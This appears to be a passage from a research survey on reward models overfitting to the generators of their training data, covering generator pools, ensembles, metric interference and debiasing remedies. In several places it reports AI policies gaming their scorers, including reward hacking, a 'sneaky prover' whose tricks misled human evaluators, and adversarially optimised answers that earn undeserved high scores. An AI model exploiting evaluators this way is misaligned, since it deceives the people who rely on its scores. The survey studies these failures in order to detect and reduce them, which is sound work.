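*Joint-policy correlation* measures how much score agents lose when they are paired with partners from other training runs. A large loss means that the agents learned habits that work only with their own partner. In a laser-tag game, agents that had learned independently lost a large part of their score with unfamiliar partners, even though every run had used the same rules and training method.

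For a generator and an evaluator, the score could be the share of the generator's answers that the evaluator accepts. The invented figures below show why the experimenter would also need an answer key.

| What the pairs learned | Accepted by own evaluator | Accepted by other runs' evaluators | Loss | Correct by answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real quality | 90% | 88% | 2% | 88% |
| A different easy convention in each run | 90% | 45% | 50% | 40% |
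| The same easy convention in every run | 90% | 89% | 1% | 40% |

A large loss would reveal private conventions like those in the second row. The test would miss the shared blind spot in the third row because every evaluator has it. A shared blind spot is a real possibility if all runs start from the same base model, since the easiest shortcut for one run is probably easy for the others too. Runs with unrelated base models would make a better test.

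When one model plays both roles, the evaluator in each original pair judges its own writing, while evaluators from other runs judge another model's. A model's preference for its own text would then add to the loss even if the two roles had not adapted to each other during training.

Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once, so they could not swap partners between runs. *EVOLM* paired a finished rubric generator with different judges, but the original judge had stayed fixed during training. Kirchner and colleagues came closer to the test described here when they replaced their trained verifier with people working under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately. Both the helpful prover's way of writing and the sneaky prover's tricks therefore carried over to evaluators outside their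 training.

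## Does training on a diverse pool reduce the overfitting?

Training a scorer on answers from many generators should make any single habit less useful to it, because a habit that marks the better answer for one pair of generators may mark the worse answer for another. A few small experiments support this, as does theory under certain conditions. The experiments also suggest that which generators write the chosen and rejected answers matters more than how many generators there are.

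### How pooling weakens a shortcut

With a single pair of generators, the accuracy with which a habit such as using headings predicts the label depends on the gap between the two models' rates. Curci and colleagues extend this result to a pool. Let $\Delta_i$ be the gap for the two generators behind pair $i$, meaning the chosen model's rate minus the rejected model's rate. Their Proposition 2 gives the accuracy over the whole dataset as

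$$\overline{\mathrm{Acc}}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lvert \mathbb{E}_i[\Delta_i] \big\rvert$$

Gaps with opposite signs offset each other in the average. If the gap is +0.5 in half of the pairs and −0.4 in the other half, the average gap is 0.05, and a rule that picks the answer with headings is right 52.5% of the time. On the first half alone, the same rule would be right 75% of the time.

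The accuracy falls all the way to 50% only if the habit doesn't affect the labeller's choices. A judge that favours headings will choose answers with headings whichever generator wrote them, so adding generators doesn't remove this bias.

Style must also be unrelated to quality across the pool. Suppose every pair has one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model, strong models use headings in 70% of their answers and weak ones in 40%, and the labeller picks the strong model's answer 80% of the time. Headings then appear in 64% of chosen answers and 46% of rejected ones. A rule that picks the answer with headings, and guesses when both or neither have them, would agree with the labeller 59% of the time. Adding a hundred more models with the same rates wouldn't change that. Curci and colleagues acknowledge this correlation and point out that a larger pool doesn't obviously reduce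 it.

The generators must also vary within each kind of prompt, because a scorer can learn a different shortcut for each kind. In the example with gaps of +0.5 and −0.4, one pair of models might write all the mathematics answers and another pair all the letters. A scorer could then use these shortcuts to be right 75% of the time on one half and 70% on the other, or 72.5% overall.

Mixing the generators within each domain makes this harder. It is still possible, because Proposition 2 covers only one habit at a time. If other features of the text reveal which two models wrote a pair, a scorer can still learn when headings are a good sign and when they are a bad one. Pooling therefore replaces a simple shortcut with a more complicated one, which training is less likely to find.

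### Nine generators instead of two

Curci and colleagues tested the idea with nine generators and no judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by score on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tests. For each prompt, they picked two tiers at random, drew a model from each, and labelled the higher tier's answer as chosen. They also built a dataset using seven generators from their single-pair experiments, in which three large models wrote the chosen answers and four smaller ones wrote the rejected answers.

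The table shows how DPO on each dataset changed the average score of four models over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Trained model | Average single pair | Seven generators | Nine generators | Original dataset with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |
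| Mean | +0.42 | +0.65 | +1.01 | +2.54 |

The nine-generator data beat the average single pair for three of the four models. On average, it closed a little over a quarter of the gap between single pairs and the original dataset.

All of that improvement came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The four models gained 6.6 points on it with nine generators and 1.5 with single pairs. On the other six benchmarks, they gained an average of 0.1 points with nine generators and 0.2 with single pairs.

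IFEval was also one of the three tests that determined the tiers. Models in the top tier score 71% to 77% on it and those in the bottom tier 16% to 47%, so the chosen answers usually came from models that were much better at following instructions. The new ranking rule could explain the gain on IFEval even if pooling did nothing to weaken shortcuts. The rule can't be the whole explanation, though, because the tiers also differ widely in mathematics and coding, where the trained models gained little.

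The seven-generator dataset tests pool size more cleanly because it still labels the larger model's answer as better. It beat the average single pair by only about 0.2 points. However, no model in it wrote both chosen and rejected answers, so a scorer could match every label by recognising the three large models.

Even with nine generators, only the middle tier wrote both kinds of answer. If the models within a tier behave alike, and the top, middle and bottom tiers use headings at rates $p_H$, $p_M$ and $p_L$, the average gap is

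$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[(p_H - p_L) + (p_H - p_M) + (p_M - p_L)\big] = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(p_H - p_L)$$

The middle tier's habits cancel, but two-thirds of the gap between the top and bottom tiers remains. If the top tier used headings at a rate of 80% and the bottom tier at 30%, headings would predict the label 67% of the time, compared with 75% for a single pair with those rates. A scorer that recognised all nine authors would still match every label, because the author's tier decided the label. The experiment therefore weakens individual shortcuts but does not meet Proposition 2's conditions for removing them.

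Training on the nine-generator data worked about as well as training on the best of the five single pairs. It beat the best pair by 0.1 points for Qwen2 and 0.4 for Gemma, but trailed it by 0.4 for Qwen1.5 and 0.7 for Mistral. Developers don't know in advance which pair is best, so a pool may still help them avoid a bad one.

### Who writes the two answers in a pair

The PRISM dataset shows that a large pool of generators isn't enough to prevent this overfitting. It had 21 generators, yet their identity was the strongest predictor of how Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models treated a pair of answers. When the two answers come from different generators, recognising those generators helps to predict the winner, however many the dataset has.

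Singh and colleagues removed this clue by drawing both answers in each pair from the same generator. A scorer can then use only the patterns that separate a generator's good answers from its bad ones.

A pool can help with those habits too. Let $\delta_g$ be how much more often a habit appears in generator $g$'s chosen answers than in its rejected ones. If every pair has a single author, the habit predicts the label with accuracy

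$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lvert \mathbb{E}_g[\delta_g] \big\rvert$$

Suppose one model numbers its steps 20 percentage points more often when it is right, and another does so 20 points less often. Whether the steps are numbered predicts the label 60% of the time for either model alone, but only 50% of the time in an equal mixture of the two. Developers can use many generators and still draw both answers in each pair from the same one, since the two steps address different shortcuts.

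Same-generator pairs have drawbacks. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models did worse on them, and a scorer trained only on such pairs isn't trained to compare answers from different models. That matters for ranking models on a leaderboard, but not for training a policy by reinforcement learning, where the scorer compares answers from the same policy.

Developers who want to keep mixed pairs could balance them instead. If model A beats model B in 700 of 1,000 comparisons, dropping 400 of A's wins leaves 300 wins for each model, so knowing which model wrote an answer no longer helps predict the label. This discards 40% of the data, along with the evidence that A's answers are usually better. The scorer would then have to learn that from the content of the answers.

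### Adding a second generator to a verifier's training data

The most direct measurement of the effect of pool size comes from *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026), which trained a small verifier called Precog-RM to predict whether a tool-using agent's attempt at a task would succeed. A frozen text encoder turns each action and each response from the environment into a list of numbers, and a small transformer combines these into one point that represents the whole attempt. To judge a new attempt, Precog-RM checks whether its point is closer to the average of four known successes at that task or to the average of four known failures.

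Gill and colleagues collected attempts by three models on three agent benchmarks and trained a separate version of the verifier on attempts from each combination of models. They tested every version on tasks that weren't in the training data. The scores below are AUROC values, where random guessing gives 0.5.

| Verifier trained on attempts by | Judging DeepSeek-V3.2 | Judging Qwen3-Next-80B | Judging GPT-5-mini |
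|---|---|---|---|
| The same model only | 0.827 | 0.886 | 0.861 |
| One other model (average of two) | 0.772 | 0.817 | 0.795 |
| Both other models | 0.801 | 0.868 | 0.837 |
| All three models | 0.840 | 0.893 | 0.863 |

The average transfer gap falls from 0.063 when training on one other model to 0.023 when training on both, so adding the second generator closes almost two-thirds of the gap. The gap shrinks for all three models being judged.

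Every version trained for the same number of steps, but the larger pools also contained more attempts, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. Adding a second model's attempts produced an average gain of only 0.009 when the verifier judged a model already in its training data, compared with 0.040 for unfamiliar models, so most of the benefit probably came from having another generator.

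The experiment used only three models, and the effect of going from one generator to two is weak evidence about the effect of going from 20 to 40. Precog-RM also receives eight labelled attempts at each task it judges, which help it adjust. An ordinary reward model doesn't receive these attempts, so it might depend more on the variety of its training data.

A verifier trained on a single generator can also transfer well if its form limits the shortcuts it can learn. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) learns checks, written as Python programs, from GPT-4.1's outputs. These checks often worked on other models' outputs, improving F1, a score that falls with both missed detections and false alarms, by up to 54.4 points. In a few cases they brought no gain or a slight loss, as with GPT-5.4 on a function-calling test. The checks may have transferred as often as they did because a program that checks for a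 required field can't respond to an answer's tone.

### Training a reward model to recognise authors

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, take the opposite approach and teach a reward model to recognise authors on purpose. Their method, POLAR, gives the reward model a prompt $x$, a reference answer and a candidate answer. In pre-training, one language model writes the reference $a_1$ and a candidate $a_2$, and a different model writes another candidate $b$. The training loss is

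$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\big)$$

The reward model first learns, without anyone judging the answers, to give the higher score to the candidate that has the same author as the reference. It then learns from 150,000 human rankings, each of three answers, to score the second-best answer above the worst, with the best as the reference. In reinforcement learning, it rewards a policy for answers that resemble a good reference.

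Recognising which model wrote an answer does less harm here than in ordinary preference data, because no model is always the right author. A model's answers should score highly when it wrote the reference and poorly when another model did, so a fixed bonus for one model's style wouldn't lower the loss.

The pool has 184 generators: 53 base models, 53 chat models, and 78 snapshots from one training run of InternLM3-8B. The snapshots make up 42% of the pool, so it is less varied than its size suggests. The base models and snapshots generated about 99% of the 3.6 trillion tokens in the pre-training data.

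When Llama-3.1-8B trained against the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR, its average over 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 56.3. With the best of five conventional reward models, it reached 49.6. But the conventional reward models had no reference answers, so Dou and colleagues also trained reward models without some of POLAR's components. The table gives the resulting averages for another policy, InternLM3-8B-Instruct.

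| Reward model used to train the policy | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Human rankings only | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and references | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Human rankings, references and pre-training | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Pre-training added about 3 points with the smaller reward model and 2.4 with the larger one. The reward models without pre-training were competitive on fixed answers, so the benefit appeared mainly when a policy trained against the reward models.

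These results support pre-training on a large pool, but they don't show how large the pool has to be. The scaling experiments varied the number of parameters and the amount of computation, and the comparison above removed pre-training. The same number of tokens from ten generators might have worked as well. Some of the benefit may also come simply from more training.

POLAR also depends on whoever writes the references. A policy rewarded for resembling one model's answers could adopt that model's style along with its quality. But copying alone doesn't explain the results, because fine-tuning InternLM3 directly on the same references left its average at 56.4, compared with 63.2 when POLAR used them to score the policy's answers.

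The human rankings may also contain clues about which model wrote each answer. Dou and colleagues describe the three answers to each prompt as coming from one policy, but their appendix describes a different procedure for most prompts, which combines two answers from a public dataset with a third from a leading model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. If the leading model usually won, its answer would usually become the reference, and the reward model would learn mostly from comparisons between the two dataset answers.

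### Pools of evaluators

Developers can also pool evaluators in an ensemble, where several reward models score each answer and the developers use the average or the lowest score. If one of five reward models gives a three-point bonus for a cheerful opening, averaging cuts the bonus to 0.6 points, and taking the lowest score usually removes it. Neither method helps if all five models give the bonus.

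*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), an early study of reward-model ensembles, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because their members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pre-training runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Choudhury's process reward models, which were trained on different parts of the same data, also made similar errors.

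As with He and colleagues' checking strategies, the benefit of an ensemble depends on how much its members' errors overlap. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines the scores of many imperfect verifiers and reports how strongly those scores correlate. It treats a low correlation as a sign that the verifiers are diverse and therefore more worth combining. But two accurate verifiers will have correlated scores because both are usually right. The correlation between their errors is a better guide, though measuring it requires knowing the correct answers.

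An ensemble of reward models also can't make up for a narrow pool of generators. Five reward models built on different base models can all learn the same generator artifact if they train on the same preference pairs. Their agreement would then make scores based on that artifact look reliable.

### Should the evaluator be related to the generator?

In the RewardBench 2 experiments, reward models from the policy's own lineage trained it better than more accurate reward models from a different lineage. This is evidence against choosing an evaluator from a different family than the generator, though varied evaluators are useful because their errors differ, which suggests making that choice.

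In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) argue for an evaluator from another model family. Their method needs no labels or trained reward model. It gives each token in the policy's answer a higher reward the more probable that token is under a separate language model, which they call the verifier.

If $\pi$ is the policy and $\phi$ the verifier, the average log-probability of a whole answer is

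$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\ln \phi(y \mid x)\big] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \phi) - H(\pi)$$

The first term on the right measures how far the policy's answers are from what the verifier would write, and $H(\pi)$ measures how varied they are. Training therefore makes the policy's answers more like the verifier's and less varied. If the verifier is the policy's own starting model, the distance is zero at the start, so the policy can raise its reward only by giving less varied answers. With a different model as the verifier, the policy can also raise its reward by writing more like that model. The method adjusts the rewards at each token position, so it follows this formula only approximately.

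Gorbett and Shirazi trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with several verifiers, then had two language models compare its answers from before and after training. Counting a tie as half a win, the trained model won 63.0% of the comparisons when it had served as its own verifier and 70.0% when it had been trained with a Gemma verifier.

The Gemma verifier had about 4 billion parameters, eight times as many as the Qwen one, so its size could explain the difference. Larger verifiers generally did better, and the smallest Gemma model, with 270 million parameters, was among the worst. A Qwen verifier with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than the one with 0.5 billion, which suggests that model family matters too. Separating the two explanations would require a Qwen verifier as capable as the large Gemma one.

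Other runs show no clear advantage for unrelated models. With a Gemma verifier, a trained Gemma policy beat its untrained version 61.2% of the time, compared with 55.0% for an unrelated Llama policy and 71.4% for a Qwen one. The policies started from different levels of ability, so the comparison is rough.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because the evaluators got their information from different sources. The reward models in RewardBench 2 learned to judge quality from labelled pairs, and sharing a lineage with the policy may have helped them stay accurate as the policy's answers changed. The verifier in the other experiment had no labels, so it could help only by adding information that the policy lacked.

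The label-free reward is also biased by design. It consists entirely of a preference for text typical of a particular language model, which Fein and colleagues treated as a fault in reward models. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that a policy could drift towards the verifier's style. They saw no sign of this, but they didn't test long training runs, and their policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

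Developers can make different choices for different parts of the system. For example, they could start a reward model from the policy's own lineage, train it on the policy's answers, and take the labels from an unrelated evaluator. Testing whether this combination works best would require varying the reward model's starting point and the source of its labels separately, using equally accurate labellers.

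### Evidence from games and image models

Research on games offers clearer evidence that varied partners help. Agents that learn together can score much lower with unfamiliar partners, as the previous section described. Lanctot and colleagues reduced this drop by training agents in levels. Agents at the lowest level act at random, and those at each higher level learn to play with a mixture of agents from the levels below.

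On the smallest laser-tag map, ten levels of training reduced the loss with unfamiliar partners from 34.2% to 5.5%. On the largest map, the loss fell from 71.7% to 15.0%, and the average score with unfamiliar partners rose from 5.7 to 15.9. Most of this benefit came from the first few levels, since the loss on that map was already 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five.

Variety also lowered performance in a path-finding game. Agents that learned independently already worked well with unfamiliar partners, and training in levels lowered their average score with their original partners from 108.7 to 90.2. Games differ from preference data because their score is the true objective, so a high score can't be the result of an error that evaluators share.

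Detectors of generated images offer a different comparison, because they are meant to recognise an image's source. *CNN-Generated Images Are Surprisingly Easy to Spot... for Now* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) trained a detector on images from one generator and tested it on images from 11. It worked well on many of the generators it hadn't been trained on, partly because the researchers had randomly blurred and compressed the training images. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) later found that this kind of detector did poorly on images from diffusion models, which work differently. Varying the training images can therefore partly replace varying the generators, but a detector that works on related generators may still fail on a new kind.

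A pool can also include earlier versions of the same generator. Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2017) did this in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*. They drew half of the generated images in each training batch from a store of older ones, so that the discriminator, the network that tells generated images from real ones, would keep detecting faults it had already learned to detect.

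A *league* extends this idea to both sides. The generator trains against current and past evaluators, so it can't succeed by exploiting a weakness that only the latest one has. The evaluator trains on answers from current and past generators, plus extra material such as answers that developers have optimised to earn undeserved high scores. However, many evaluators could agree on every answer collected so far and still disagree about the next generator's answers, so a league needs reliable labels for new answers as the generator changes.

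## How can the overfitting be detected and reduced by other means?

Developers who can't widen their generator pool can still measure how far a scorer depends on particular models. Some checks need only a set of existing answers, and one needs a trained policy. Developers can also change how they train a scorer or how it computes its scores, although experimenters have tested these remedies mostly on biases they already knew about.

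### Checks on existing answers

Developers should hold out whole generators as well as prompts, because new prompts alone don't reveal overfitting to a generator. With six generators, they could train on answers from four and test on answers from the other two. Those two should come from model families that are absent from the training data, since models in the same family, such as Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, probably write similarly. If accuracy stays high, the scorer works on answers from those two models, but answers from a model released next year or from a policy after reinforcement learning may differ more from the training data.

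If accuracy falls, a full cross-pair table shows how much of the drop is a transfer gap. Filling in the table requires training a separate scorer on each generator. Even if the table shows no transfer gaps, the scorers may all share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, and so judge poorly.

A classifier given only style features measures how well a scorer could predict the label without judging content. The experimenter records features such as length, headings, bold text and opening phrases, trains a logistic regression on half of the prompts to predict the chosen answer, and measures its accuracy on the other half. Each kind of task needs its own classifier, because style preferences that differ between tasks can cancel out over a whole dataset. Accuracy near 50% shows only that the recorded features don't predict the choice in the simple combinations that a logistic regression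 can use.

High accuracy shows that a shortcut exists but not that the scorer uses it. To test this, an experimenter can split the test pairs by whether style points to the right answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) did this for length on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. One reward model, FsfairX, was right on 95.1% of pairs where the better answer was longer and 77.9% where it was shorter. Another, GRM, scored 89.9% and 89.3%. The two groups of pairs also differ in content, but GRM scored nearly the same on both, so the content differences probably don't explain all of FsfairX's drop.

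To test dependence on the evaluator, developers can have a judge from another model family relabel the same answers, but two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked several language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. The models matched human labels 70% to 74% of the time. Two judges with that accuracy and independent errors would agree on about 60% of the summaries, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 89%. Some of their shared errors may be faults in the labels, since the human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Even so, judges from different companies aren't independent, so the test should include some answers that people have labelled carefully.

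### Why the trained policy needs an outside evaluator

None of these checks covers the answers that a policy learns to write to score well. To test those, developers have to train a policy against the scorer and then grade its answers with an evaluator that was not used in training.

Machine translation shows what happens without this separation. Researchers in that field score translations with *metrics*, which are programs or trained models. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines *metric interference* as using the same metric, or a related one, both to develop a system and to grade it.

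Suppose a metric's score is the true quality of a translation plus an error. Picking the candidate with the highest score favours good translations, but it also favours translations that the metric overrates. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, only half of the gain in score is real on average. Let $\Delta$ be that gain, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between this metric's errors and those of a second metric whose errors are equally large. The second metric will then report a gain of

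$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,\Delta$$

Switching to a second metric removes only part of the exaggeration in a measured gain if its errors are correlated with the first metric's. Suppose the first metric shows a gain of 2 points when the real gain is 1. The second metric would show a gain of 1 if its errors were unrelated to the first metric's, but 1.5 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

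Pombal and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English sentence and used a metric to choose among them. The metrics COMET and BLEURT are models trained to predict human ratings, while chrF counts the character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

| Metric that chose the translation | chrF | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
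| None (the model's default output) | 43.2 | 87.2 | 72.9 |
| COMET | 39.8 | 88.4 | 72.6 |
| BLEURT | 38.9 | 87.1 | 74.3 |

When either COMET or BLEURT was used to choose the translations, its own score rose and the other's fell slightly. In the other three language directions, however, choosing with either metric raised both scores, as we would expect if their errors overlap. We can't tell from the fall in chrF whether the translations got worse, because chrF can give a low score to a good translation that uses different words from the reference.

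Human ratings show the overfitting more clearly. At WMT24, a yearly translation competition, automatic metrics ranked a system that used COMET in this way first in all 11 language pairs, but the human raters didn't. Replacing COMET with xCOMET or MetricX wouldn't have helped. On a measure of agreement with the human rankings, for comparisons involving this system, COMET scored 0.828, xCOMET 0.820 and MetricX 0.822.

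Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the interfering metric. Their method, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET's score from several other metrics, using translations chosen without COMET. It then uses the predicted score in place of COMET's to grade the affected system. Agreement with human rankings rose from 0.678 to 0.685 on comparisons with the strongest rival systems and didn't change over all systems. Using only metrics that compare a translation with a reference worked better, with agreement of 0.851 over all systems.

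Gehrmann argues that reward models and metrics do the same job, even though researchers study them separately. In his citation analysis, fewer than 10% of the papers cited in one field belonged to the other. This separation can hide interference, because developers often use metrics to label training data for reward models and pay little attention to which metric they used. An evaluator that seems independent may therefore have influenced the reward model before policy training began. Checking an evaluator's independence requires tracing the sources of both the reward model's labels and the rewards in the final run.

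A policy that passes this check has improved by that evaluator's standard. The result is weak evidence about a policy that starts from a different model. An evaluator that was not used in training can also share a bias with the scorer.

### Test sets with answers from many models

Training a policy for every candidate scorer is expensive, so developers would like a fixed test that predicts the outcome. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 ways to build one, mostly for mathematics problems. They tested 14 public reward models and measured how badly each one went wrong when it picked the best of up to 1,024 answers:

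$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k \lvert f(t) - g(t) \rvert \, dt}{\int_0^k f(t)\, dt}$$

Here $t$ measures how strongly the selection favours high scores, $k$ is its largest value, $f(t)$ is the true reward of the selected answers and $g(t)$ is the reward model's score for them. A $\gamma$ of zero means the two curves coincide. Reward models with a high $\gamma$ should score low on a good test set.

The table gives the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that each test design explained ($r^2$), for answers from two policies. In every design shown, the correct answer was a human solution that GPT-4o had rewritten step by step. The designs differ in the source of the wrong answers.

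| Wrong answers for each problem | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| One, always from Gemma 2 27B | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| One, always from Qwen1.5 7B | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Three style variants of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |

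Drawing the wrong answers from many models helped even when the number of answers stayed the same. But when the correct answers were the original human solutions, wrong answers from a random model did no better than wrong answers from Qwen (0.25 against 0.29). The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, so length alone could often distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Varying the source of the wrong answers doesn't fix this problem when all the correct answers come from a noticeably different source.

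The best designs also predicted how well a policy would do after PPO training, with an $r^2$ above 0.83. One design that predicted $\gamma$ almost perfectly had a lower $r^2$ for PPO, 0.74, so Kim and colleagues warn against tuning a benchmark to $\gamma$. With only 14 reward models, though, the difference between 0.83 and 0.74 could be due to chance. Their smaller checks on code and safety used nine reward models to select among 16 answers and didn't train policies. In the safety check, the new design ranked reward models in roughly the right order, but its $r^2$ was not significant.

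These results concern the pool of answers in a test set, so they don't show that a scorer trained on many generators would produce a better policy.

### Giving less weight to pairs that depend on style

In *DynaCF*, Liu and colleagues look for shortcuts while the reward model trains. Before training, fixed rules produce edited versions of each chosen answer that remove surface features such as formatting, stock phrases and padding. During training, the current reward model scores the original and edited versions. If the chosen answer leads the rejected one by $m$ points in its original form and by $m_k$ points in edited version $k$, the pair's sensitivity to style and its weight in training are

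$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lvert m - m_k \rvert + \mu F, \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

where $K$ is the number of edited versions, $F$ is the share of them that reverse the verdict and $\mu$ sets the penalty for a reversal. Suppose the chosen answer leads by 0.8 points and removing its bold text cuts the lead to 0.5. The pair's weight is then 0.7. If the edit puts the chosen answer 0.2 points behind, the weight falls to the minimum of 0.1.

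On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, the method raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model had stopped preferring the worse answer but had not learned to pick the better one. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training, because a reward model that hasn't yet learned any shortcuts can't be used to identify the pairs that will teach them.

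The rules can remove a generator's cheerful opening but not its usual way of structuring an argument. Liu and colleagues tested the reward models on benchmarks and did not train policies with them.

### Correcting the score after training

Shinoda and colleagues intervene when the reward model scores an answer, without changing its training. They choose five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the words of the prompt. They use 500 examples to find the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with each feature. During scoring, they replace the activity of each of these neurons with its median over the examples, so answers of different lengths produce the same activity in the neurons most closely tied to length.

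The correction changed fewer than 2% of the neurons. On the hard part of RM-Bench, GRM improved from 45.7% to 47.6%, but FsfairX fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. The search for the best settings selected about 21,000 neurons in GRM and 1,900 in FsfairX, which may explain the difference.

The correction helped more when the reward models were used to train policies. Shinoda and colleagues used GRM to label answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained the same Llama model on those labels with DPO. Correcting GRM raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5% to 41.9%, slightly above the 40.6% it reached with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. A simple length penalty gave a higher adjusted rate, 44.5%, but cut the unadjusted win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%, whereas the neuron correction raised it to 50.1%.

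The method intervenes on neurons but selects them by correlation. A neuron that is active for long answers may also respond to thoroughness, and fixing its value would discard both signals. Developers must also name the features in advance.

### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

Adversarial training can find faults that nobody has listed. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a policy to write answers that one reward model rates highly and another rates poorly. If an answer's score under the target reward model $r_1$ is above the average for ordinary answers, the adversary earns

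$$r_1(x, y) - \lambda\, r_2(x, y)$$

where $r_2$ is the second reward model. The experimenters tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12, so the adversary gained most by finding answers that $r_2$ considered terrible. They then paired about 1,000 of these answers, labelled as rejected, with ordinary answers, labelled as chosen, and retrained the target from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

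The attacks exposed strange scoring patterns in leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human raters confirmed that the reward model had scored the worse answer higher in 79% to 100% of sampled cases. Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another, partly because the adversary searches for answers on which two reward models disagree.

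Policies trained with adversarially trained reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary ones, as judged by models including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, which had no part in the training. The whole procedure took about three times as much computing. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a standard benchmark would not have shown most of the benefit.

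The method is poorly suited to finding generator artifacts. If both reward models learned from the same preference data to favour one model's headings, they would agree about those headings, and the adversary would get little reward for using them. Each side of the new pairs also comes from a single source, with the adversary always producing the rejected answer. Adding more than about 1,000 of these pairs made the trained policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to overfitting on examples that are too similar. The adversary, the retrained reward models and the policies all started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so it isn't clear whether the protection extends to other generators.

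### Refreshing the reward model during training

Choudhury's game-playing experiment refitted the reward model to new wins and losses as the policy improved. For tasks without such outcomes, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, propose an update that takes less compute. Their reward model takes as input both the text of each answer and the policy's hidden states, which are its internal representation of that answer. After every training step, the method pairs the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, as chosen, with the lowest-scoring one, as rejected, and updates a small part of the reward model on these pairs.

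No new verdicts enter the process, so if the reward model overrates answers with a certain opening, one of those answers will often have the highest score and the update will strengthen the mistake. Results from Huang and colleagues show this danger. When they updated the reward model on its own rankings without giving it the hidden states, the policy's win rate on a summarisation task fell to 66.9%, from 75.3% with a frozen reward model. With the hidden states, the win rate was 81.6%.

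The full method also raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval from 28.4% to 34.5%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. The labels for these pairs came from outside the reward model, so the gain reflects more than increased confidence in its existing predictions.

It is less certain that the refresh keeps the reward model accurate as the policy changes. The UltraFeedback pairs aren't the policy's answers from late in training, and the improvement may come from the extra information in the hidden states. The error bound that Huang and colleagues derive includes a term for the shift in the policy's answers, but the refresh doesn't change that term. A direct test would have people label the policy's answers from late in training and compare how well the refreshed and frozen reward models predict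 those labels.

None of these four remedies has been tested on a held-out generator and compared with a scorer trained on that generator. The experiments on reweighting and neuron correction targeted known surface features. The adversarial and refreshing methods don't need a list of features, and their policies produced new kinds of answers during training, which is the closest any of the four came to being tested on an unseen generator.

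### When removing one bias strengthens another

Correcting a known bias can push a policy towards a different bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model and subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in the answer. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

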